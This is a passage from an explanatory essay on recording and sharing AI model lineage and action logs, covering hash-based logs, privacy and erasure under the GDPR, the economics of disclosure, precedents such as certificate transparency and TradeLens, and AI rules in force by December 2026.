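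The costs rise when companies share the log. If ten organisations each keep a full copy, they store 1.8 petabytes of content a year between them, most of it of no use to nine of the ten. Companies can put less on the shared log, but each way of doing so gives up some evidence:

| Method | Added to the shared log each day | Evidence given up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 1% of tasks, with their content | 5.1 GB | Everything about the other 99% |
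| Register one hash a minute for all records | About 1.4 MB | The order of records within the minute, and the log's own check of each one |
| Register every record but store content elsewhere | 10 GB | Any assurance that the content will still exist |

**Sampling** has to keep or drop all of a task's records together. If the insurer kept each record independently with a probability of 1%, all five records of a refusal would survive once in ten billion claims. Sampling whole claims works well for finding common faults. A month's sample would contain 600 claims, and if the misread date mattered in 0.9% of claims, as in the recall example, the sample would include at least one affected claim 99.6% of the time. But it would probably miss the burst-pipe claim, so the insurer couldn't explain that refusal to the customer. As in a replay audit, an outsider should choose the sample after the company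 has committed to the full day's records.

With **batching**, the fraud company builds a hash tree over each minute's roughly 6,900 records and registers only the root. It can still prove that any one record was in the batch, using 13 hashes. But it must keep the records and hashes itself, and it can rewrite any of that minute's records until the minute ends. Birkholz and colleagues allow a more limited kind of batching in SCITT, in which the log checks every statement separately and batches only the final steps of adding statements to the log and issuing receipts. This preserves the check of each signature, but the log has to receive all ten million statements.

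An investigator who needs many records can save space with a combined proof, which leaves out hashes that several proofs have in common. Malkapuram and colleagues put its size at roughly

log₂(n) + k × log₂(n/k)

hashes for k records out of n. For 1,000 records out of ten million, that is about 13,300 hashes, compared with 24,000 for separate proofs.

**Storing content off the log** loses the least evidence, provided the record includes a hash of the content. The event format that Malkapuram and colleagues propose has a hash for the policy and version in force but none for the action's input or output, so a record could show that an agent approved an invoice without showing which one. Storing content by its hash also removes duplicates. If 40 of the 50 kilobytes are standing instructions repeated in every prompt, the company can store them once and cut the daily 500 GB to about 100 GB without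 losing evidence.

### What hashes and timestamps give away

A log can reveal details of a company's business even if it contains only hashes. The insurer adds six entries per claim, so anyone who sees its hourly checkpoints can estimate how many claims it handles and notice a surge after a storm. In a shared log, outsiders could also see that the fraud company's entries regularly appear within a second of the insurer's and conclude that one supplies the other.

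SCITT lets an issuer register a hash of a statement's contents, but the issuer's name and the subject stay readable. A subject such as `invoice-reader-for-acme` would let the contractor's competitors identify Acme as a customer to approach. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that someone who compares a log with the services around it may learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. Issuers can reduce these leaks by using random subject names and by registering statements at fixed times in batches of a fixed size, padded with dummy entries. The simplest protection is to keep the log private and publish only its checkpoints.

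Hashes of guessable data can also reveal the data. Suppose R1 contains an ordinary hash of the invoice's date and amount. There are 365 dates in a year and 500,000 amounts up to £5,000, which gives 182.5 million combinations. A modern graphics card can test more than a billion hashes a second, so it would find the right one within about a fifth of a second.

A long random salt prevents this, as in the seller's hash tree, but it also breaks the links between companies' records, because companies that choose their own salts get different hashes for the same data. The insurer can send its salt to the fraud company along with the claim details so that both can record the same hash, but the salt then stays secret only if both companies protect it.

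### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

A salted hash hides a whole record until its owner reveals the data and salt, but a company often wants to reveal only part of a record. The fraud company can hash each field with a separate salt and sign the list of hashes. It can then show a regulator the score of 88 and keep the reason secret. This takes little computation, but the company must reveal a field in full or not at all, so it can't show that the score was above 80 without revealing that it was 88.

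BBS+ signatures, which Zhou uses in the slower version of the agents' certificates, are more flexible. The issuer signs the certificate as a list of separate facts, such as the model, the tools and the rate limit. The agent can then prove that it holds a valid signature on the whole list while revealing only some of the facts. It can also prove statements about the hidden facts, for example that its model is on an approved list. If only one model is approved, this proof reveals which model the agent uses.

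A zero-knowledge proof can go further and show that the declared model produced the answer, without revealing the prompt or the weights. Zhou puts the cost at about 120 seconds per interaction. Here are the costs for one check and for the fraud company's ten million steps:

| Check | Time for one | Computing time for ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | 97 microseconds to verify | 16 minutes |
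| BBS+ proof | 14.7 milliseconds to create, 13.8 to verify | 41 hours to create, 38 to verify |
| Proof of the model's whole calculation | About 120 seconds | 38 years |

BBS+ takes about 142 times as long to verify as the ordinary certificate, but four processor cores could handle the whole load. Proving every calculation would take nearly 14,000 machines, but three would be enough for the insurer's 2,000 claims a day. The 120-second figure may also be out of date. Attestable's newer system would need about two seconds for a reply of 100 word-pieces, though its security assumptions may differ. The fraud company could already prove disputed scores, as long as it kept the inputs.

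### Erasing a customer from a permanent log

Under European data-protection law (the GDPR), the insurer must delete the burst-pipe customer's data once it has no legal reason to keep it, but an append-only log doesn't allow deletion. The most detailed official guidance on this conflict is the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The EDPB, the board of the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version on 7 July. The guidelines don't bind a British insurer, but UK law includes the same right to erasure. The guidelines apply only in part to a log that one company controls, although the EDPB suggests the same measures could be useful there.

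The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It advises companies to keep personal data off the chain and to design the system so that deleting the outside data makes the remaining entries anonymous. How well this works depends on what the log contains:

| In the log | What the insurer deletes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | The key | Nobody can read it until someone breaks the encryption or finds a copy of the key |
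| Salted hash | The data and the salt | Nobody should be able to link it to the customer, unless the salt leaked or the hash function fails |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The data and a secret random number | Nobody can recover or recognise the data |

Encryption is the weakest option for a permanent log, since the EDPB expects time to overtake even the best algorithm. A perfectly hiding commitment doesn't have this problem. A common version, the Pedersen commitment, is

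C = gᵈ × hʳ

Here d is the data written as a number, r is the secret random number, and g and h are public values in a finite number system. They are related by h = gˣ, where nobody knows x. For any other data d′, the number

r′ = r + (d − d′) ÷ x

gives exactly the same C. After the insurer deletes d and r, C therefore fits every possible invoice equally well, however powerful the computer examining it. The weakness is on the other side. Anyone who worked out x could pretend to have committed to a different invoice, and a large quantum computer could do this. The insurer would be exchanging a long-term risk to the customer's privacy for a long-term risk to the evidence.

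Deletion has to reach every copy, because if the fraud company keeps the claim details and the salt, the hash in the insurer's log can still be traced to the customer. The action records can help because they show who received the data. The employee who approved the refusal signed it with a personal key, and the EDPB treats a public key as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. The EDPB's retention limit also covers the entries signed with that key.

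After a successful deletion, the log's proofs still work, and nobody can tell what the customer's entries meant. This is the law's purpose, but it can also help a company hide a mistake. The insurer should log the date and legal ground of each deletion, without naming the customer, so that an auditor can at least notice a sudden rise in deletions.

### What remains in dispute

Lawyers disagree about whether a salted hash is personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, and the ruling led to differing interpretations, according to Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026) in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*. A witness that sees a hash but never the salt could argue that it holds no personal data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) accept that the answer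 may vary between entities, but the blockchain guidelines, which the EDPB adopted the same day, call the hash personal data without saying for whom.

The blockchain guidelines also seem inconsistent. One passage recommends keyed hashes and commitments to prove that data exists, and a later one advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain. The later passage may apply only to ordinary hashes, but its wording doesn't make that clear. A cautious company would use a perfectly hiding commitment, which neither passage warns against.

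In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) refused to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani had objected to the suggestion that erasure might require deleting an entire blockchain, but the final version keeps that possibility for systems designed without a plan for deletion.

The law may change. MLex reports that the European Commission proposed a definition of personal data that depends on who holds the data, and that the EDPB strongly urged member states not to adopt it. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

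### Getting a correction to those who relied on a record

Correcting a record is easier than erasing it, because a new entry can cancel an old one. The EDPB accepts this kind of correction for some errors in personal data, even though the first entry stays visible. Reaching people who have already acted on the old entry is difficult. The insurer's receipt for the contractor's February statement shows that the statement is in the log, but not that it is the latest one.

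A log's operator could prove which statement is the latest by keeping a second hash tree that holds only the newest statement for each subject. The insurer would ask for the current entry and its proof before using a model. SCITT permits logs to offer such proofs but requires only proofs of inclusion. A proof that a statement is the latest also covers only one log, so it can't rule out a correction that the contractor registered in another.

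The more often the insurer checks for corrections, the fewer claims a bad model can affect. With a daily check, the insurer would process at most 2,000 more claims after the correction appeared. The contractor could instead issue statements that expire after a week unless it renews them, which would limit the damage to 14,000 claims even if the insurer never checked. But if the contractor went bankrupt, its good models would also lose their statements within a week. An expired statement must still count as evidence of what the insurer relied on in April, so investigators need to judge its validity as of the date in the log.

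Zhou's control software checks for withdrawn certificates every time an agent asks for access. This stops the agent from acting now, but someone still has to send a warning about the decisions it has already made. The GDPR already requires such warnings for personal data. If the insurer corrects the customer's repair date, it must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong one, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. R4 shows that this includes the fraud company. The contractor could adopt the same rule for models by keeping a list of customers and asking each for a signed acknowledgement, so that it knows whom to follow up with.

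Stolen keys need a different kind of correction. If a thief takes the contractor's key on 1 May, customers can still trust statements that the log accepted before that date. If the thief takes the log's own key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the operator to return the log to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This also removes honest statements registered after that point, so their issuers have to register them again.

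Deleting records can also prevent errors from being corrected. If the date error is discovered after the insurer has erased the April claims, the contractor can still warn the insurer, but nobody can work out which customers to repay. The insurer could reduce this risk by deleting the invoices and prompts early and keeping only the claim number, model hash, dates and decision for as long as the customer can sue. In England, that is usually six years for a breach of contract.

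## Who would run a shared ledger, and why anyone would write to it

Package URLs, salted hashes and witnessed logs would let the contractor share an honest record of its invoice reader. They don't give it a reason to. Suppose the contractor has 20 customers, and that over a year the record would have these effects:

| | Contractor | 20 customers | People with a valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the data and keeping the record | −£10,000 | | |
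| Extra legal claims, on average | −£30,000 | | +£30,000 |
| Fewer wrong decisions, shorter investigations | | +£100,000 | |
| Total | −£40,000 | +£100,000 | +£30,000 |

Overall the record is worth £90,000 more than it costs, and the contractor still loses £40,000 by writing it.

The customers could pay. At £2,000 each the contractor breaks even and every customer is £3,000 ahead. But once the record is in a public log, a customer who paid nothing can read it too, so each has a reason to wait for the others. They also can't easily tell an honest record from an invented one, which might cost the contractor only £500 to write. If both fetch the same price, honesty pays only when

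q × F > £40,000 − £500

where q is the chance that someone exposes the invention and F is what the contractor then loses. If q is 5%, F has to be more than £790,000, and a small contractor may not have that much to lose.

Customers can also refuse to buy a model that has no record. Suppose the contractor makes £4,000 a year from each customer. If one refuses, the contractor loses less than the £40,000 cost it avoids by not providing a record, so it lets that customer go. It would do better to provide the record only if at least eleven customers refused.

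Companies sometimes don't name a model's parent even when they had permission to use it. Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming the base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed the link after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot said the use was part of an authorised partnership, and a Cursor founder called the omission "a miss". It may have been an oversight, but the launch post did include prices and test scores, and a company that presents a model as its own has little to gain from naming someone else's.

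### Secrets, lawsuits and rivals

**Trade secrets.** A trade secret loses its legal protection once its owner publishes it, and the choice of data and settings may be most of what the contractor has to sell. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, and the AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing in part that it exposed trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason not to publish a detailed record, but a weak reason not to keep one or show it to a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

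Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books came to roughly $3,000 a book, so an itemised list of training data can help a rights holder work out what to ask for. A company that licensed all its data would benefit from publishing the same kind of list. Buyers can infer very little when a company publishes no list, though, because Erfan and colleagues found no dataset declared for most popular models. In theory, every company that licensed all its data should publish a list, which would make a missing one suspicious.

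**Liability.** The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. That makes it riskier to hide a record, but a company that never kept one has nothing to disclose. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, so keeping no records protects a company less than it otherwise would, though it still helps. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help the burst-pipe customer with her refused claim.

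Rivals who exchange commercially sensitive information can break competition law even if they never agree on a price. If several home insurers wrote to one log, the timing of their entries alone could reveal such information. Members would also run a legal risk if they agreed to buy only logged components and then made it hard for new suppliers to join the log. An independent operator, delayed or padded entries, and open membership rules would reduce both risks.

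Somebody also has to pay for checking the records. Verifying a signature costs almost nothing, but an audit that replays part of a training run takes skilled people and computing time. If the contractor hires the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. If each customer hires its own auditor, they may pay for the same work 20 times. The customers could instead share one auditor and require the contractor, in its contract, to cooperate.

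Automation should reduce the work of writing the record. Radanliev and colleagues report that their system reduced manual oversight by 63% in a simulated test. But the contractor would probably spend the most effort getting answers from the company that sold the invoices.

### How browsers made certificate logging universal

Certificate authorities faced a similar choice. Logging exposed their mistakes, while most of the benefit went to website owners and visitors. In 2015, Chrome began requiring logging for extended-validation certificates, a premium kind. After Symantec issued certificates for Google's domains without permission, Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to every new public certificate from the end of April 2018. Apple adopted a similar requirement that October, and Firefox did so in 2025.

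Chrome played the same role for certificate authorities as the eleven customers did for the contractor. An authority could not sell certificates that triggered a warning in the most popular browser, and logging each one cost it very little.

Parts of this carry over to AI. A hub could refuse to publish a model without a signed statement naming its parent, and model-loading software could be set to run only models that have a receipt. A large buyer such as a government could put the same condition in its contracts.

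The differences are large, though. Every visitor to a website already receives its certificate, so logging revealed fairly little. Some companies objected that the logs would expose the names of their internal servers, but those names are far less sensitive than a list of training data. A browser can check a log's timestamp instantly, whereas no program can check that the contractor named all its datasets. And anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that skips the check. A rule like Chrome's could therefore get a short statement attached to most models on a hub, but it couldn't ensure that the statements were complete. It also wouldn't apply to the fraud company's model, which never leaves the company's servers.

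### What happened to software bills of materials

For software, the push for bills of materials came from governments. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of these bills, call the US executive order of May 2021 a turning point and say it mandated them for software sold to federal agencies. But the White House guidance that followed let each agency decide whether to ask for one. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in January 2026, but agencies may still ask for one.

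Companies have found it easier to produce these lists than to use them. In November 2026, more than five years after the order, *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduced an interview with Allan Friedman, a pioneer of the idea, about what organisations should do with the data once they have it. This is one practitioner's emphasis and not a measurement, but there are good reasons why the lists would sit unread. Radanliev and colleagues cite studies in which different generators produced different bills for the same software. A buyer who receives two conflicting lists has to investigate before using either. Somebody also has to keep matching every entry against new warnings and decide which warnings matter.

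The same could easily happen with AI. The £100,000 in the table assumes that all 20 customers look at the record. If the contractor sends a bill of materials and 18 of them never look at it, the benefit falls to £10,000 and the record no longer pays for itself. The contractor would still satisfy a rule that only requires suppliers to produce bills of materials. A better rule would also require a test of whether customers can use them, such as announcing a fictitious fault in a dataset once a year and timing how long each company takes to find its affected models.

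### Why TradeLens closed

TradeLens is the closest precedent for a ledger shared by rivals. Maersk, then the world's largest container line, and IBM launched it on a permissioned blockchain in 2018 to replace the paper documents that pass between shippers, ports, customs offices and carriers. Other carriers hesitated because a competitor partly owned it. The head of Hapag-Lloyd, a German rival, said publicly that an industry platform needed joint governance and that one controlled by Maersk and IBM would not work.

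Several of those carriers, including Hapag-Lloyd, joined in 2019, and TradeLens then said it covered more than half of the world's seaborne container cargo. But in November 2022 Maersk announced that TradeLens would close. It said the platform worked but wasn't commercially viable because the global industry had not fully collaborated. TradeLens went offline in early 2023.

Maersk had a reason to blame its rivals' reluctance rather than its own product, but the rivals had expressed much the same reluctance from the start. The blockchain didn't help, because they objected to the company that set the rules and fees. An AI laboratory would be just as reluctant to send its records to another laboratory's log.

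A lineage ledger does have an advantage over TradeLens because it can be useful even when only one company writes to it. If only the contractor registers its models, its 20 customers can already search for a bad one, and the ledger becomes more useful as others join. A port using TradeLens saves little if it still has to handle paper for half its containers, because it must run two systems.

### What the law requires in December 2026

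Some laws require companies only to keep AI records, while others require companies to give those records to customers or publish them.

| Rule | What the company must do | Who can see the result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | The company; authorities on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
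| EU AI Act, suppliers to those systems | Agree in writing what information and technical access to provide | The customer | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Those two groups | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, training data | Publish a summary of the content used | Everyone | Since 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
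| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Draw up a bill of materials for software and connected products | Authorities on request | 11 December 2027 |
| US guidance on bills of materials | Nothing; it is voluntary | Whoever the supplier chooses | In effect |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The earlier of the new dates covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that have their own safety laws. The regulation also extended fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover to suppliers that breach their duties, so a supplier will risk a fine if it refuses to give its customer the information the law requires. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that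 the same regulation simplifies documentation for smaller companies.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. To claim the exemption, a company has to know what its design was on the relevant date and what has changed since. If its hosted model can change while keeping the same name, the company may not know.

The high-risk rules would not have helped with the burst pipe, even in an EU country, because the list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance but leaves out home insurance claims. Even for listed systems, six months is a short time to keep logs. A log from 9 April could be gone by 10 October, and the customer might sue years later.

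The public summary of training data goes furthest, but it lacks detail. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, so 250 poisoned documents would never show up in it. The duty also doesn't normally cover small adaptations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The contractor's fine-tuning used far less than that, so nobody has to publish anything about the American invoices. Cursor told reporters that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, which would mean its own training used about three times as much as the original, well over the threshold. Under the template, Cursor's summary would then need to name the model it had modified.

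The Cyber Resilience Act would bind the insurer's tool-server supplier if it sold its software in the EU. Zhang and colleagues point out that the supplier must keep the bill up to date throughout the product's life. The legal minimum is a list of direct dependencies, which would miss a library several dependencies down, like the one behind Log4Shell. The supplier doesn't have to publish the bill or give it to the insurer.

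The United States has other official guidance besides CISA's. Zhang and colleagues describe a NIST profile from July 2024 that adds checks on provenance and the integrity of datasets. Other official guidance recommends recording hashes of the model files and the times of training runs, according to Radanliev and colleagues. Suppliers have to follow any of this guidance only if a buyer writes it into a contract.

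### Rules about a model's origin

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives proposed rules that would depend heavily on lineage. Their Republican chairs had spent seven months examining how American companies use open-weight models from China. They recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

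To enforce this, an agency has to know which models are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Since the weights are free, there may be no invoice either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, although DoorDash had deployed 25 families of their models. That count includes only families that cost at least $5,000 to run, so there may be more. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), more than 100,000 models are derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone.

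Ancestry tests can't replace declarations at this scale. Suppose an agency screens 1,000 suppliers' models, of which 100 secretly descend from a banned family. With Stemma's error rates it would catch about 88 of them. But it would have to compare each model with every banned family. With 25 families and a 1% false-positive rate for each, the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent model is

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%

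if the errors are independent. That is about 200 of the 900 innocent models, more than twice the number of correct flags.

The rule also needs to define a model's national origin. Composer 2 descends from a Chinese model but is about three-quarters American if measured by computing power. Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Qwen, told Reuters that its AI activity is overwhelmingly on "U.S.-origin models". Nobody can check that claim until someone decides whether an American adaptation of a Chinese model counts as U.S.-origin. The committees also argue that Chinese developers extracted much of their models' ability from American ones, which would make some of the banned models descendants of American models if training on another model's output counts as descent.

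The chairs seem to recognise the gap, because they also recommend a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials, and one group of recommendations has the heading "Know What Is Running". If the ban comes before these measures, it falls mainly on companies that answer honestly. A supplier that honestly recorded a Chinese base model would then lose a federal contract as well as spend the £40,000 or so, while a supplier that renamed its model would keep the work.

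A second American proposal has the same defect. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a plan to make companies post their use of Chinese models on their websites, to discourage that use by "name and shame". It wasn't clear in November whether the plan was gaining support. A company can disclose only what it knows, and one that expects public criticism has a reason not to ask its suppliers whether they use Chinese models. The story also reports that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

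### Who could run it

| Operator | Why companies might trust it | What it could reach | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | It already stores the files and can hash them | Open-weight models, but few hosted ones and no action records | It wants uploads, so it may keep its rules easy |
| Cloud company | It runs the training jobs and can supply hardware reports | Whatever runs on its machines | It sells models too, and could make its log hard to leave |
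| Industry consortium | Rivals share control | Its members' components | The largest members write the rules |
| Public body | It has no product to sell and can compel entries | Companies under its jurisdiction | Governments can use the log against foreign rivals |
| Linked private logs | Each company keeps its own records | Companies that have agreed by contract | A dominant buyer can dictate terms |

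A hub has the most practical power over open-weight models. It could require every uploader to name a parent model or sign a statement that there isn't one, much as Chrome required certificates to be logged. It would lose some uploads to less strict sites, so it will probably move slowly. A cloud company can supply the best evidence of how a model was trained, but a laboratory that competes with Google or Amazon may not want either company to hold the only copy of its records. A ledger run by a hub or a cloud company could fail, as TradeLens did.

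A consortium solves the ownership problem if its small members have real votes. The Open Source Security Foundation already hosts Sigstore in a similar way. However, nobody has to join a consortium. A public body can make people join, but only in its own territory, and the House report gives Chinese developers little reason to trust an American public body.

Different operators could do these jobs. The EU's digital product passport, which Zhang and colleagues describe, requires manufacturers to provide machine-readable data on materials and repair, accessible for five to ten years after a product leaves the market. The companies hold most of that data, and the central registry stores little more than identifiers. An AI ledger could use the same arrangement. Companies would keep detailed records in their own witnessed logs, and a consortium would run a small public index with each model's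 hash, its parent's hash and a contact for recalls. Regulators in several countries could act as witnesses. Anyone who captured the index would then learn very little from it, and another operator could rebuild it from the companies' logs.

### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The best argument for making the record compulsory is that, by the contractor's figures, it is worth more than it costs, but neither the contractor nor any single customer has enough reason to create it. A legal duty would also bind the contractor's rivals, so the contractor wouldn't lose business to a competitor that discloses nothing. And a recall can't wait for every company in the chain to decide whether to respond.

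Opponents of mandatory disclosure can point to the bills of materials that nobody uses. A company required to disclose can fill in every field and say nothing useful, as the scores of public AIBOMs suggest. The burden is heaviest for small suppliers, who have no compliance staff. Detailed public records would show attackers which companies run a vulnerable component and show competitors how to copy a product. Developers might also stop releasing weights and offer only hosted models, which are much harder for outsiders to examine.

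Most of these objections are to publication, and apply much less to a duty to keep a record and pass it on in confidence. That duty would provide most of the benefit, since it is the customers who gain the £100,000. A sensible law would therefore require suppliers to keep each model's lineage for as long as someone could sue over its use, give it to customers and investigators on request, and publish only what a recall needs. It should penalise false entries more heavily than honest mistakes, because a contractor that expects the same penalty for both has less reason to admit an error. Small suppliers could use a shorter form, but it would still have to include the parent model and the data sources.

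Such a law would still depend on customers reading what they receive. It would have let the insurer ask the contractor in February where the invoices came from, and someone who handles British claims might have wondered about the dates.
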